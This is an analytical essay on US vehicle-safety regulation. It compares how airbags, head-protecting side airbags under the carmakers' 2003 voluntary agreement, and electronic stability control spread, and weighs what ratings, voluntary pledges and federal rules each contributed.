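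But the rule doesn't explain why carmakers chose airbags when automatic belts were $180 cheaper than even a driver's airbag. In 1987 and 1988, more than 90% of the complying cars had automatic belts. Kahane attributes the later shift to the public's preference for airbags, and once Chrysler committed to them, its rivals risked looking out of date. The rule probably strengthened that preference. In 1975 a customer could decline the airbag and keep the $200, but in 1990 the alternative was often an automatic belt. It is hard to say how much of the shift came from competition and how much from a greater interest in safety, because the two happened together.

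Congress did not require airbags until December 1991, when the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act mandated them at both front seats in all new cars from September 1997, and in most light trucks and vans a year later. Half of new cars already had a driver's airbag when the act passed, but only 4% had one for the passenger. The act's main effect was therefore to require passenger airbags and to stop carmakers from complying with automatic belts alone. All new cars had both airbags a year before the deadline, but this was not purely voluntary, because companies knew the deadline was coming.

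While carmakers could choose between airbags and cheaper automatic belts, they sold 31 million cars with automatic belts, and more than 7 million of those cars were still on the road in 2011. The airbag requirement exempted vehicles with a maximum loaded weight above 8,500 pounds, and some of these had no airbags.

### Children killed by airbags

Early airbags killed people in crashes they would otherwise probably have survived. By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed the deaths of 191 children and 92 adult drivers from airbags in relatively low-speed crashes. To inflate in time, an airbag could burst out at 200 miles per hour or more, which endangered anyone within a few inches of it. Babies in rear-facing seats were always that close. Unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked, and short drivers often sat near the steering wheel.

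Kahane estimates that the first generation of passenger airbags raised the risk of death for children in the front seat by 22%. For babies in rear-facing seats, the risk in a head-on impact was about five and a half times as high as without an airbag. The federal test contributed to this by encouraging forceful airbags. It required cars to protect an unbelted dummy in a 30 mph crash into a barrier, which was a sensible priority when fewer than 20% of people wore belts. By the mid-1990s most people wore belts and needed less force.

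Regulators had some warning. *Passive Restraints for Automobile Occupants* (1979), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, said that tests had found a potential danger to people sitting out of position. Three years later, *The Bag and the Belt* concluded that airbags' benefits far outweighed such risks, partly because the GM cars had a good record.

That record was too small to be reassuring. From 1998 to 2003, NHTSA confirmed 75 child deaths over 213 million vehicle-years of first-generation airbag use, or about one per 2.8 million vehicle-years. At that rate, the chance of even one such death in GM's 10,281 cars over ten years would have been roughly 4%. Coleman's 441,000 cars would have had one or two over the same period. Parents in the 1970s put more children in the front, so the true risk then was probably higher, but a small trial could still easily have missed the problem.

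NHTSA had identified 30 deaths from airbags by late 1995. In March 1997 it allowed a gentler test, and carmakers quickly reduced the force of their airbags, mostly by using less propellant. Almost all new vehicles had the redesigned airbags by model year 1999. Confirmed child deaths per vehicle-year were 83% lower with the new design, and adults lost no measurable protection. A third generation, phased in from 2003 to 2006, usually has a weight sensor that turns off the passenger's airbag for a small child. NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths from these airbags by January 2009.

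These deaths are the strongest evidence that spreading a safety feature early can spread its faults. If airbags had stayed optional for longer, fewer children would have sat in front of the dangerous design. The counterargument is that many more people would have died because of the delay. Kahane estimates that front airbags saved a net 42,856 people by the end of 2012, including 35,849 drivers. Passenger airbags saved 7,228 people aged 13 or older and killed a net 220 children. Even in 1996, the worst year for children, they saved 92 passengers aged 13 or older and killed 21 children.

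The overall case for airbags holds despite this objection, although they saved fewer lives than NHTSA had predicted. In 1977 the agency expected them to cut deaths by 40% and save 9,000 people a year. The measured reduction for drivers was 12%, and airbags saved an estimated 2,930 lives in 2012. The net figure also doesn't settle whether the outcome was fair, because the children who died had not chosen the car or the seat. Testing at close range with child dummies after the 1979 warning might have prevented many of their deaths without delaying the benefits to adults.

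The safer airbag design in new cars did not protect children riding in older ones. About three quarters of the estimated child deaths from first-generation airbags occurred in 1998 or later, when most new cars already had the safer kind. For families with older cars, the main protection was to put children in the back. Pickup trucks without a suitable back seat could have a switch to turn the passenger's airbag off, but protection then depended on someone setting the switch correctly, and passive restraints were supposed to work without anyone having to act. In a survey of 3,182 pickups in 2000, the airbag was on for 26% of front passengers aged one to six and off for 56% of those aged 70 or older.

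## Side airbags: the 2003 agreement among carmakers

In December 2003, fifteen carmakers that together sold almost every new vehicle in the United States promised drivers better head protection in side crashes. They set a deadline of September 2009 and reported meeting it, a year before the matching federal rule began to apply. The equipment reached cheap cars as well as expensive ones, so this is one of the strongest cases for a voluntary commitment. But regulators had already told the companies to expect a rule if the industry did not act.

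### Why heads were at risk

Side crashes killed 9,270 people in the United States in 2004, and the danger had grown as Americans bought taller vehicles. *Automakers Agree to Voluntary Rules for S.U.V. Safety* (Hakim, 2003) reports that light trucks, which include SUVs, pickups and minivans, rose from a fifth of the market in 1980 to more than half by 2003. In a crash, these vehicles deliver their force four to eight inches higher than a car does, so the hood can strike the head of a person in the car they hit.

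Among people killed on the struck side of fairly new vehicles, the share hit by light trucks rose from 27% in 1991 to 39% in 2004, while the share hit by cars fell from 29% to 15%. These figures come from NHTSA's September 2007 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Protection in Interior Impact*. Trees and poles accounted for 20% to 23% of the deaths, most of the remainder that had a single clear cause.

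The federal side-impact standard, FMVSS 214, did little to protect heads. Its crash test dated from 1990 and used a dummy that could not properly measure head injury. The barrier that hit the car represented the lower vehicles of the early 1980s, and its front end did not reach the dummy's head (Insurance Journal, 2005). Carmakers could pass the test by padding and strengthening the doors.

Airbags offered better protection, but the type mattered. A torso airbag inflates from the seat or door to cushion the chest. A curtain airbag drops from the roof over the side window to cushion the head. A combination airbag rises from the seat to cover both. Volvo made torso airbags standard on its 1996 cars, and BMW introduced an inflatable tube for the head in 1998.

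### What the companies promised

In early 2003 Jeffrey Runge, the head of NHTSA, warned carmakers that the government would regulate if necessary but preferred voluntary standards. Some executives told Hakim anonymously that they went along because they saw little choice and thought it better to get credit for the changes. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted a rule instead. Brian O'Neill, the president of IIHS, which helped organise the talks, said he would walk out if they became a "charade" to cause more delay.

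The carmakers announced their commitment on 4 December. They based it on the head injury criterion (HIC), a score that engineers calculate from the acceleration of a dummy's head:

HIC = the highest value of (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *A*^2.5

*A* is the average acceleration, in multiples of gravity (g), between times *t*₁ and *t*₂, which are in seconds. The calculation uses the interval of the crash that gives the highest score, up to a maximum length of 15 or 36 milliseconds. The score rises steeply with acceleration. A steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds gives about 420, and a steady 80 g for the same time gives about 860.

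By 1 September 2007, at least half of each company's new cars and light trucks had to meet one of two limits for the driver. One was a score of 779 or less over 15 milliseconds in the IIHS side test, without the head touching the barrier. The other was a score of 1,000 or less over 36 milliseconds in a sideways crash into a pole. From 1 September 2009, every vehicle had to meet the 779 limit in the IIHS test.

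The companies promised a test result rather than airbags. The Auto Channel's *Automakers Enhance Occupant Safety With New Voluntary Commitment* (2003), which reproduces the announcement, mentions side airbags only as one example of technology carmakers might use. Engineers were therefore free to find something cheaper, but a company could not comply by installing an airbag that failed to protect the head.

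The 100% mark mattered more than the 50% mark for buyers of cheap cars. A company could reach 50% by equipping its more expensive models or by selling enough airbags as options, but it could reach 100% only by protecting drivers in the base versions too.

### The small-car tests of March 2005

IIHS published side-crash ratings for 13 small cars about 15 months after the promise. In its test, a 3,300-pound barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side at 31 mph. The barrier is 12 inches taller than the one in the federal test, so it reaches the heads of the two dummies in the car, each the size of a small woman.

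IIHS tested three of the 13 models twice, with and without optional side airbags. Of the 16 results, 14 were "poor", its lowest rating. The Chevrolet Cobalt and Toyota Corolla earned "acceptable", the second-highest rating, with the optional airbags and "poor" without them.

IIHS's *Moderate overlap front* reports a head injury score of 620 for the driver dummy in a Cobalt with the optional curtain airbags. Without them, the barrier hit the dummy's head and the score was 1,604. The limit in the carmakers' promise was 779, so the Cobalt met it only with the option. The curtains made little difference to the dummy's chest, which compressed by about 4 centimetres in both tests.

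IIHS tested the base version of each car first. When side airbags were optional, it ran a second test with them only if the carmaker requested it and paid for the car, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS Test Doesn't Bode Well for Smaller Cars*. General Motors requested second tests for the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, and Toyota requested one for the Corolla. DaimlerChrysler did not request one for the Dodge Neon, which did so badly that IIHS's chief operating officer, Adrian Lund, called it "a disaster".

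This practice encourages carmakers to make airbags standard. A company that sells them as an option gets a published poor rating for its base version, while one that puts them in every car is rated only with them. But the second test weakened the incentive. GM and Toyota could advertise an acceptable rating that applied only to buyers who paid more, and IIHS ranked the Cobalt and Corolla with optional airbags as the best small cars overall. Three months later, it ranked the Chevrolet Malibu with optional side airbags at the top of the moderately priced midsize cars, alongside the Volkswagen Jetta, which had them as standard.

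Side airbags typically cost $500 to $700 as an option, according to Insurance Journal (2006). NHTSA estimated that curtain and torso airbags together cost $243 per vehicle. The figures may not cover the same equipment, but the gap suggests that carmakers earned a good margin on the option, which is the usual reason for selling products in price tiers.

Four of the cars that rated poor had standard head-protecting airbags: the Hyundai Elantra, Kia Spectra, Suzuki Forenza and Volkswagen New Beetle. Their driver head scores were good or acceptable, but their structures let the barrier push too far into the cabin and injure the chest or pelvis. Three of the four were inexpensive, so low prices did not rule out standard airbags. All four probably met the carmakers' promise, because it covered only the head.

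*Dodge Neon, Ford Focus and VW New Beetle Among Small Cars...* (Durbin, 2005) reported that GM and DaimlerChrysler responded by saying their cars met federal requirements. However, the federal side test did not measure blows to the head. Joan Claybrook, president of the campaign group Public Citizen, used the crash-test results to press NHTSA for a stronger rule in *Crash Tests Highlight Need for Improved Side-Impact Safety Standards* (2005).

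GM made side airbags standard on the Cobalt from the 2008 model year, around the time of the 50% mark. Fleet buyers could still order cars without them, and IIHS warned that these cars would eventually go on sale to the public.

### Did the companies keep the promise?

In August 2009 the carmakers announced that 100% of their "applicable vehicles" would meet the agreement from 1 September. Lund said in the statement that the companies had moved faster than the government could have through regulation (The Auto Channel, *Automakers Achieve Enhanced Safety with Voluntary Commitment's September 1st Milestone*, 2009).

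The word "applicable" excluded vehicles with a maximum loaded weight above 8,500 pounds, which meant the heavier pickups and vans. It also excluded any model that its maker decided could not practically comply and would otherwise have to leave the market. The promise did not cover passengers, although curtain airbags often protect them too.

Each company decided which of its own models complied, and the companies reported their progress to NHTSA every year. Their two trade associations and IIHS then reported the final result. IIHS was not fully independent, because it had helped create the agreement, but outsiders could use its published crash tests to check many of the models.

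A better check comes from Kahane (2014), in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Curtain and Side Air Bags*, who identified the equipment on vehicles in fatal crashes. These vehicles are not a perfect sample of sales, but no carmaker chose them:

| Model year | Head-protecting side airbags | Torso airbags only | No side airbags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| 2002 | 12% | 15% | 73% |
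| 2003 | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| 2004 | 19% | 8% | 72% |
| 2005 | 24% | 4% | 72% |
| 2006 | 34% | 3% | 64% |
| 2007 | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| 2008 | 67% | Under 1% | 32% |
| 2009 | 86% | Under 1% | 13% |
| 2010 | 95% | Under 1% | 5% |
| 2011 | 97% | 0% | 3% |

The 2008 and 2010 model years roughly match the two deadlines, and the shares of 67% and 95% fit the companies' account. Some of the remaining 5% were probably heavy pickups that the agreement didn't cover.

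In the early years, the share of models that offered side airbags was higher than the share of vehicles in Kahane's data that had them. According to Just Auto, 40% of 2003 models offered head-protecting side airbags, 24% as standard and 16% as an option. By 2006, about four in five models offered them. In Kahane's data, only 15% of 2003 vehicles and 34% of 2006 vehicles had them. Part of the difference may come from the kinds of vehicles that end up in fatal crashes, but a model also counted as offering the airbags even if few of its buyers paid for them.

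In the second part of the agreement, carmakers promised to line up the front structures of light trucks with car bumpers. Greenwell (2012), in *Evaluation of the Enhancing Vehicle-to-Vehicle Crash Compatibility Agreement*, compared trucks built just before and just after their makers certified them. Deaths in the cars they hit fell by 8% overall. They fell by 17% for SUVs but rose by 5% for pickups, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The companies kept this part of the promise too, but Greenwell found only some evidence of a benefit, not enough for a firm conclusion.

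### What the federal rule added

NHTSA proposed a stronger version of FMVSS 214 in May 2004, five months after the carmakers' announcement, and finalized it in September 2007. Carmakers asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Protection in Interior Impact* (2008) moved the start of the phase-in from September 2009 to September 2010. Most vehicles had to comply by September 2014 and convertibles a year later.

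| | 2003 agreement, final stage | 2007 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Tall barrier into the side | Barrier into the side, and car into a pole at an angle |
| People represented | Small woman driving | Small woman and average man in front; small woman in the back |
| Injuries measured | Head | Head, chest, abdomen and pelvis, depending on the dummy |
| Heaviest vehicles covered | 8,500 pounds | 10,000 pounds |
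| Who decided on exclusions | The carmaker | NHTSA |

In the new pole test, the car slides into a rigid pole at up to 20 mph, moving 15 degrees forward of straight sideways. This small change in angle can make a narrow airbag ineffective. A 1999 Nissan Maxima with a combination airbag scored 130 for head injury in the older, perpendicular test and 5,254 in the new one, which was also 2 mph faster.

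The carmakers' main trade association objected to using the small dummy in the pole test. It calculated that only 0.28% of the relevant tree and pole crashes involved people between 47 and 61 inches tall. NHTSA replied that this analysis included many minor injuries, which hid the pattern in severe crashes. Drivers up to 5 feet 4 inches tall made up about 28% of the people killed or seriously injured in side crashes into narrow objects. The agency expected that adding the small dummy to the pole test would save 78 more lives a year than using the larger dummy alone.

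NHTSA's own crash tests supported its case. All the vehicles below had side airbags, and the rule's limit for head injury was 1,000:

| Vehicle in the pole test | Average man | Small woman |
|---|---|---|
| Ford Expedition | 689 | 5,661 |
| Saturn Ion | 806 | 5,203 |
| Toyota Sienna | 667 | 2,019 |
| Ford Five Hundred | 422 | 1,173 |
| Subaru Forester | 2,054 | 160 |

The small dummy sits lower and closer to the steering wheel. In three of the first four vehicles, its head hit the front edge of the curtain, which had not inflated, and in the Five Hundred the curtain opened too late. In the Forester, the crash instead pushed the seat-mounted airbag out of the way of the larger dummy's head. All five vehicles had side airbags, so an equipment list would not have shown these problems.

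A good IIHS rating did not guarantee a pass either. The Jetta had a good rating, but in the pole test the force on the small dummy's pelvis was 7,876 newtons, above the limit of 5,525. The carmakers' commitment did not cover the pelvis. NHTSA also wanted a federal standard to assure protection for every buyer, including "those buying the most economical cars".

### How many deaths side airbags prevent

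The carmakers' announcement cited an early IIHS estimate that head-protecting side airbags cut deaths by about 45% among drivers of cars struck on the driver's side. Later studies, with data from more crashes, found smaller benefits for cars. According to HLDI, IIHS's sister organisation for insurance data, IIHS lowered its estimate to 37% in 2006 but put the reduction for SUV drivers at 52%.

| Reduction in deaths on the struck side | IIHS, 2003 (car drivers) | IIHS, 2006 (car drivers) | NHTSA, 2007 | NHTSA, 2014 |
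|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and torso protection | 45% | 37% | 24% | 31% with a curtain and torso airbag; 25% with a combination airbag |
| Curtain only | – | – | – | 16% |
| Torso airbag only | 10% | 26% | 12% | 8% |

Kahane's 2014 estimates are probably the most reliable for the whole fleet. He compared deaths of occupants on the struck side with deaths of pedestrians and cyclists hit by the same kinds of vehicle, because side airbags cannot affect the second group. If vehicles without side airbags had 100 struck-side deaths for every 100 pedestrian and cyclist deaths, and similar vehicles with them had 69, the airbags would have cut struck-side deaths by 31%. His statistical model used data on more than 73,000 deaths and also allowed for differences in drivers, roads and other safety equipment. The plausible range for the reduction from a curtain with a torso airbag is 25% to 37%, so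 the 45% in the announcement was too optimistic. The range for a curtain alone is much wider, at 3% to 28%.

### The agreement, the ratings or the coming rule?

Side airbags were spreading slowly before the agreement. The share of vehicles with any kind of side airbag was 27% in the 2002 model year and 28% in 2005. Head protection was becoming more common, but Kahane notes that some carmakers had also changed torso airbags from standard equipment to an option. Rapid growth began in 2006. Cars take several years to design, so many of the models behind that growth were designed after IIHS began its side tests in 2003, the carmakers made their promise, and NHTSA proposed its rule. These events came so close together that the dates alone do not show how much each contributed.

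The rule's deadlines cannot have caused most of the change directly, since 95% of vehicles had head protection before the phase-in began. Front airbags, by contrast, became much more common when federal deadlines arrived. Between the proposal and the final rule, NHTSA cut its estimate of the lives the rule would save from 1,027 a year to 311, and its estimate of the added cost from $177 a vehicle to $33. Part of the drop in the first estimate came from assuming that all cars would have electronic stability control, but the lower cost shows that carmakers already planned to fit most of the equipment. However, they gave NHTSA those plans in late 2006, after they had known about the proposed rule for more than two years.

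Ratings probably did more than the promise to improve the quality of protection. A curtain airbag alone could satisfy the promise, yet 80% of vehicles in the 2010 model year also had a torso airbag. IIHS ratings, the government's star ratings and the coming rule all gave carmakers a reason to protect the chest. The 2008 Dodge Avenger, Chrysler's replacement for the Stratus, had both kinds of airbag as standard and earned a good side rating after what IIHS called a dramatic improvement.

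The agreement best explains how protection reached the last vehicles to get it. Only one pickup had standard head-protecting airbags in the 2006 model year, according to Automotive Fleet. A carmaker could otherwise have left its slower-selling or cheaper models with poor ratings, but doing so after September 2009 would have broken a public promise. IIHS credited the agreement only "in part" for the growth by 2006, which seems fair. The threat of regulation led the companies to negotiate, and their deadline then brought basic head protection to nearly all new vehicles about five years before the federal rule fully applied to most of them. Short drivers who hit trees, and people in heavier pickups, had to wait for the rule.

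## Electronic stability control: fast adoption without a pledge, and who was left out

Carmakers never jointly pledged to install electronic stability control (ESC), which brakes individual wheels to keep a skidding car on the path its driver is steering. It still spread quickly, from 10% of new American vehicles in the 2003 model year to 29% in 2006. But the early systems went mostly into luxury cars and expensive SUVs, and ordinary cars caught up only after a federal rule began to apply in September 2008.

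### How ESC works

ESC builds on antilock brakes, which measure the speed of each wheel and can brake the wheels separately. It adds sensors for the steering angle, the car's sideways acceleration and its yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about a vertical axis. A car that drives halfway round a circle in 10 seconds turns 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees a second.

For a car that is holding its curve,

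yaw rate = sideways acceleration ÷ speed,

with the yaw rate in radians per second. A computer compares this figure with the measured yaw rate. If the car is turning too fast, its rear is sliding outwards, and ESC brakes the outer front wheel to straighten it. If the car is turning too slowly, its front is sliding, and ESC brakes the inner rear wheel to pull it round. Most systems also cut engine power.

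An expert can correct some skids by steering against them, but most people have never practised this. NHTSA's 2007 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*, describes a simulator experiment at the University of Iowa with 120 ordinary drivers. They faced a car backing into their lane, a curve that tightened unexpectedly and a sudden gust of wind. Drivers lost control in 50 of 179 runs without ESC and in 6 of 179 runs with it. ESC cannot add grip, so a car going much too fast will still leave the road, and it does not help a driver who has fallen asleep.

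### The studies of 2004 and 2006

NHTSA published the first large American study in September 2004. It compared models from the years just before and just after ESC became standard on them, using crash records from five states. Single-vehicle crashes were the kind ESC should prevent, and crashes between vehicles served as the control group. Cars without ESC had 1,483 single-vehicle crashes and 19,444 crashes with other vehicles. Cars with ESC had 699 and 14,090. The reduction in single-vehicle crashes was therefore

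1 − (699 ÷ 1,483) / (14,090 ÷ 19,444) = 35%.

The same calculation gave 67% for SUVs.

A month later IIHS released its own study, which compared crash rates for the same models with and without ESC in seven states. Vehicles with ESC had 41% fewer single-vehicle crashes and 56% fewer fatal ones. But CBS News' *More-Stable Cars Would Save Lives* reported that an IIHS spokesman thought it was too early to recommend ESC for every vehicle, because researchers were still working out which systems performed best. NHTSA wanted to study ordinary cars first, which would probably take another two years.

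IIHS changed its position in June 2006, after a larger study covering ten states. ESC now appeared to cut all fatal crashes by 43%, including those between vehicles, and IIHS estimated that ESC could prevent as many as 10,000 of the 34,000 fatal crashes each year. Susan Ferguson, the head of research at IIHS, called for ESC to be standard on all vehicles.

These are the main estimates of how far ESC reduces fatal single-vehicle crashes:

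| Study | Cars | SUVs or all light trucks | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 2004 | 30% | 63% | – |
| IIHS, 2004 | – | – | 56% |
| IIHS, 2006 | 53% | 59% | 56% |
| NHTSA, 2007 | 35% | 67% | – |
| IIHS, 2010 | – | – | 49% |
| NHTSA, 2014 | 38% | 56% | – |

Part of the gap between the two organisations' estimates probably comes from NHTSA's control group. If ESC also prevents some crashes between vehicles, as IIHS found, using those crashes as the control group understates its effect. NHTSA's 2007 study used a narrower control group of crashes that ESC could hardly influence, such as those where another vehicle hit the car from behind.

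Tiering by price also skewed the early evidence toward luxury cars. Mercedes and BMW models made up 61% of the cars in NHTSA's first study, and luxury GM models another 23%. The estimate for fatal SUV crashes rested on only 25 single-vehicle crashes of SUVs with ESC. When IIHS repeated its own analysis in 2010, the estimated reduction in all fatal crashes fell from 43% to 33%. Anne McCartt of IIHS could not fully explain the drop, but she suggested that people drive sports and luxury cars harder and so need ESC more often (CarAdvice's *Electronic stability control still a life saver*). Even the lower figure is well above the 12% by which front airbags reduce driver deaths.

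### Who could get ESC in 2006

In the 2006 model year, ESC was standard on 40% of models and optional on another 15%. Buyers of the remaining 45% could not get it from the carmaker at any price. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Could Prevent Nearly One-Third Of All Fatal Crashes*, which reproduces the IIHS announcement, shows how sharply brands differed:

| ESC on 2006 models | Brands |
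|---|---|
| Standard on every model | Audi, BMW, Infiniti, Mercedes, Porsche |
| At least optional on every model | Cadillac, Jaguar, Land Rover, Lexus, Mini, Toyota, Volkswagen, Volvo |
| Available on a quarter of models or fewer | Chevrolet, Dodge, Ford, Hummer, Mazda, Mitsubishi, Saturn, Subaru, Suzuki |

A count of models overstates how many people had the equipment. ESC was standard or optional on 55% of models, but only 29% of new vehicles had it. Few buyers chose it when it was optional, so IIHS's 2006 study counted some cars with optional ESC as not having it.

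Price was one obstacle. ESC cost about $300 to $800 on its own and more than $2,000 on some models that bundled it with other equipment. NHTSA put the cost at $111 for a vehicle that already had antilock brakes and $479 for one that needed both, including normal profits for the carmaker and dealer. A buyer whose car already had antilock brakes paid roughly three to seven times NHTSA's figure for ESC alone. The mark-up would be smaller, or disappear, if the option also included antilock brakes, and low sales may have raised the cost of each system. But neither factor is likely to explain a $2,000 package, in which buyers had to pay for unrelated extras to get the safety equipment.

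The lack of a common name was another obstacle. Ford sold ESC as AdvanceTrac, GM as StabiliTrak and Toyota as Vehicle Stability Control. Ferguson called the names a "hodgepodge" that was bound to confuse people when ESC was optional. A buyer who had read about the IIHS study could easily have failed to recognize ESC on an order form.

Hyundai showed that a cheaper brand could do better. In June 2006 it announced that ESC would be standard on five of its 2007 lines, with starting prices between $18,000 and $25,000, and that these would make up 70% of its sales. According to The Auto Channel's *Hyundai Leads Pack in Standardizing ESC* (2006), which reproduces the company's press release, the 2005 Tucson was the first vehicle under $20,000 with both standard ESC and six airbags. Hyundai advertised the feature with stickers on the cars, so it evidently expected safety to attract buyers.

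Hyundai extended the protection to cars well down the price range, but not to its whole lineup. None of the five lines started below $18,000, so the other 30% of sales probably included its cheapest cars.

### Why SUVs came first

ESC became standard much faster on SUVs than on cars. It was standard on 43% of 2005 SUVs and 69% of 2006 SUVs, according to Insurance Journal. The obvious reason was that tall vehicles were especially prone to rollovers, which killed more than 10,000 people a year in the United States.

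In 2001 NHTSA began rating vehicles from one to five stars for their resistance to rolling over. It based the ratings on the height of a vehicle's centre of gravity and the distance between its left and right wheels. Four stars meant a 10% to 20% chance of rolling over in a crash, and five meant less than 10%. One SUV earned four stars in 2001, 24 did in 2005 and 39 did in 2006, but none earned five. NHTSA credited the ratings with encouraging carmakers to build wider SUVs.

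However, the ratings are a poor explanation for the spread of ESC because they could not measure its main benefit. ESC mostly prevents rollovers by keeping vehicles on the road. In about 95% of single-vehicle rollovers, the vehicle trips on something such as a kerb, soft soil or a guardrail, usually after leaving the road. The ratings estimated whether a vehicle would roll over in a crash, while ESC mostly affects whether the crash happens. A carmaker could therefore prevent many deaths by fitting ESC to an SUV and improve its star rating little or not at all. The ratings may still have helped by making buyers worry about rollovers.

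The 2004 studies probably did more. After they appeared, several manufacturers announced that they would make ESC standard on all their SUVs. Low cost also helped. Only 4% of the light trucks planned for 2007, a group that includes SUVs, lacked both antilock brakes and ESC, compared with 22% of cars, so the extra cost for most SUVs was nearer $111 than $479.

But concentrating on SUVs left out about half of the people at risk. In 2005, the single-vehicle crashes that ESC might have prevented killed 7,717 people in cars and 7,480 in light trucks. ESC prevents a larger share of the truck crashes, which is a good reason to equip trucks first but doesn't justify leaving cars out.

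The companies' separate promises followed the same pattern. By June 2006, Ford and DaimlerChrysler had promised standard ESC on their SUVs, and GM had promised it on all its American vehicles by 2010, according to the Sun Journal (2006). On 13 September 2006, five days before NHTSA published its proposed rule, Ford extended its promise to every car and light truck by the 2010 model year.

### What the rule added

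NHTSA issued the final rule, FMVSS 126, in April 2007. It required each large carmaker to fit ESC to 55% of its vehicles from September 2008, 75% from September 2009, 95% from September 2010, and all of them from September 2011. Companies could count early installations towards the first three targets. The rule covered vehicles with a maximum loaded weight of 10,000 pounds or less, so it included many of the heavier pickups and vans that the side airbag agreement had left out.

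NHTSA had first proposed a slower schedule of 30%, 60% and 90%. It sped this up after seeing the companies' production plans, and based the new pace partly on how quickly they could make optional ESC standard. A company that already offered ESC as an option had done much of the engineering but left the system off most of the cars.

The rule also set a minimum quality. Some early systems could brake only the front wheels, and they reduced run-off-road crashes by 33%, compared with 48% for systems that could brake all four. FMVSS 126 required four-wheel systems. In its test, a machine swerves a vehicle one way and then the other at 50 mph before straightening the steering wheel. One second later, the vehicle's yaw rate must be no more than 35% of its peak. Because a car that barely responds to steering could pass that test, most vehicles must also move at least six feet sideways early in the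 swerve.

One member of the public asked NHTSA to standardise ESC systems without requiring carmakers to install them. NHTSA replied that millions of vehicles already had ESC and that it knew of no significant operational problems. The slow start had a real advantage, because ESC had years of crash data behind it when the rule arrived. Front airbags, by contrast, had reached millions of families before the danger to children became widely known, despite warnings from early tests. The drawback was that people who could not afford the early cars with ESC went without it while the evidence accumulated.

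### What the cost gap reveals

From production plans that carmakers submitted in the summer of 2006, NHTSA estimated that 71% of new vehicles would have ESC by the 2011 model year without a rule. It then calculated the cost of equipping the other 29%, which came to $90 for the average car and $29 for the average light truck. The equipment itself cost the same in both, so the difference shows where it was missing:

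| Planned equipment, model year 2011 | Cars | Light trucks | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antilock brakes and ESC | 65% | 77% | $0 |
| Antilock brakes only | 21% | 22% | $111 |
| Neither | 14% | 1% | $479 |

The average cost for cars is 0.21 × $111 + 0.14 × $479, or about $90. For light trucks it is 0.22 × $111 + 0.01 × $479, or about $29. Roughly $67 of the $90 came from the one car in seven that, without a rule, would still have lacked both ESC and antilock brakes, an older technology. These were probably among the cheapest cars on sale.

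NHTSA expected the rule to save 1,547 to 2,534 lives a year once every vehicle on the road had ESC. It expected ESC in all vehicles to save 5,319 to 9,611, most of them in vehicles carmakers had already planned to equip. The range for the rule is wide mainly because NHTSA was unsure how well ESC worked in pickups and minivans. For the low figure, it assumed that ESC works no better in light trucks than in cars. Cars accounted for about 945 of the lives the rule would save.

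### Why buyers and sellers had not closed the gap

American agencies must explain what problem in the market a new rule will solve. NHTSA acknowledged that "to a certain extent the market for ESC is working". The benefits greatly exceeded the costs, but NHTSA suggested that the market might still not bring ESC to nearly every vehicle if much of the benefit went to people other than the buyer, such as motorists whom a skidding car would have hit or delayed. Courts and insurers could correct this by charging drivers the full cost of the crashes they cause, but they rarely do.

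That explanation is sound in theory but weak for ESC, because most of the benefit goes to people in the car. All the lives saved in NHTSA's low estimate, and 83% of those in its high estimate, were in single-vehicle crashes. The rule would add ESC to about 4.9 million vehicles a year at an average cost of about $200. Even the low estimate is one life saved for every 3,200 of those vehicles. NHTSA valued preventing a death at $3.75 million, which makes the benefit nearly $1,200 per vehicle before discounting. A well-informed buyer who accepted that value would have paid $200 for their own safety alone.

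Poor information and price tiers fit the facts better. Buyers had to recognise ESC under a dozen names, and the official star ratings barely reflected it. Some could get it only in an expensive package, and many could not get it at all on the model they wanted. NHTSA did not test these explanations, and it did not legally have to choose between them, because Congress had already ordered it to act.

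### How much of the growth was voluntary?

The 71% figure may overstate voluntary adoption. In August 2005 Congress told NHTSA to write a rule to prevent rollovers using "stability enhancing technologies" and to finish it by April 2009. Carmakers submitted their plans about a year after Congress acted. NHTSA warned that those plans might already reflect the coming rule, in which case the voluntary share was below 71% and the government deserved credit for more than the remaining 29 percentage points.

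The share of new vehicles with ESC rose by about 4.5 percentage points a year between the 2003 and 2005 model years. At that pace, it would have reached only about 46% by 2011. That projection is probably too low, since new equipment often spreads faster after a slow start, and the share jumped by 10 points in 2006 alone. Carmakers must have settled most of the equipment on their 2006 models before Congress acted, so the jump in ESC on SUVs that year is the best evidence that they were adding it without being legally required to.

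The plans can also be compared with what carmakers went on to build. The actual figures come from NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017):

| Model year | Cars, planned | Cars, actual | Light trucks, planned | Light trucks, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 29% | 22% | 54% | 53% |
| 2008 | 36% | 25% | 64% | 69% |
| 2009 | 44% | 47% | 72% | 85% |
| 2010 | 52% | 76% | 74% | 87% |
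| 2011 | 65% | 92% | 77% | 94% |
| 2012 | – | 100% | – | 100% |

The share of cars with electronic stability control fell behind the companies' plans in 2007 and 2008. It then nearly doubled in the first year of the federal schedule and was 24 percentage points ahead of the plans by 2010. Light trucks needed a smaller increase and were ahead of the plans before the schedule began. The comparison is rough, because NHTSA had to estimate some companies' plans and Ford made its wider promise after the plans were submitted. But the timing of the increase for cars is hard to explain without the federal rule.

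Automakers had jointly promised head-protecting side airbags, which were in 86% of 2009 vehicles before their federal rule applied. ESC, which had no such promise, was in 85% of light trucks that model year but only 47% of cars, even with its rule in force. A joint deadline might have brought ESC to cars sooner. But many cheap cars would also have needed antilock brakes, making the promise more expensive to keep, and companies might have refused to make it.

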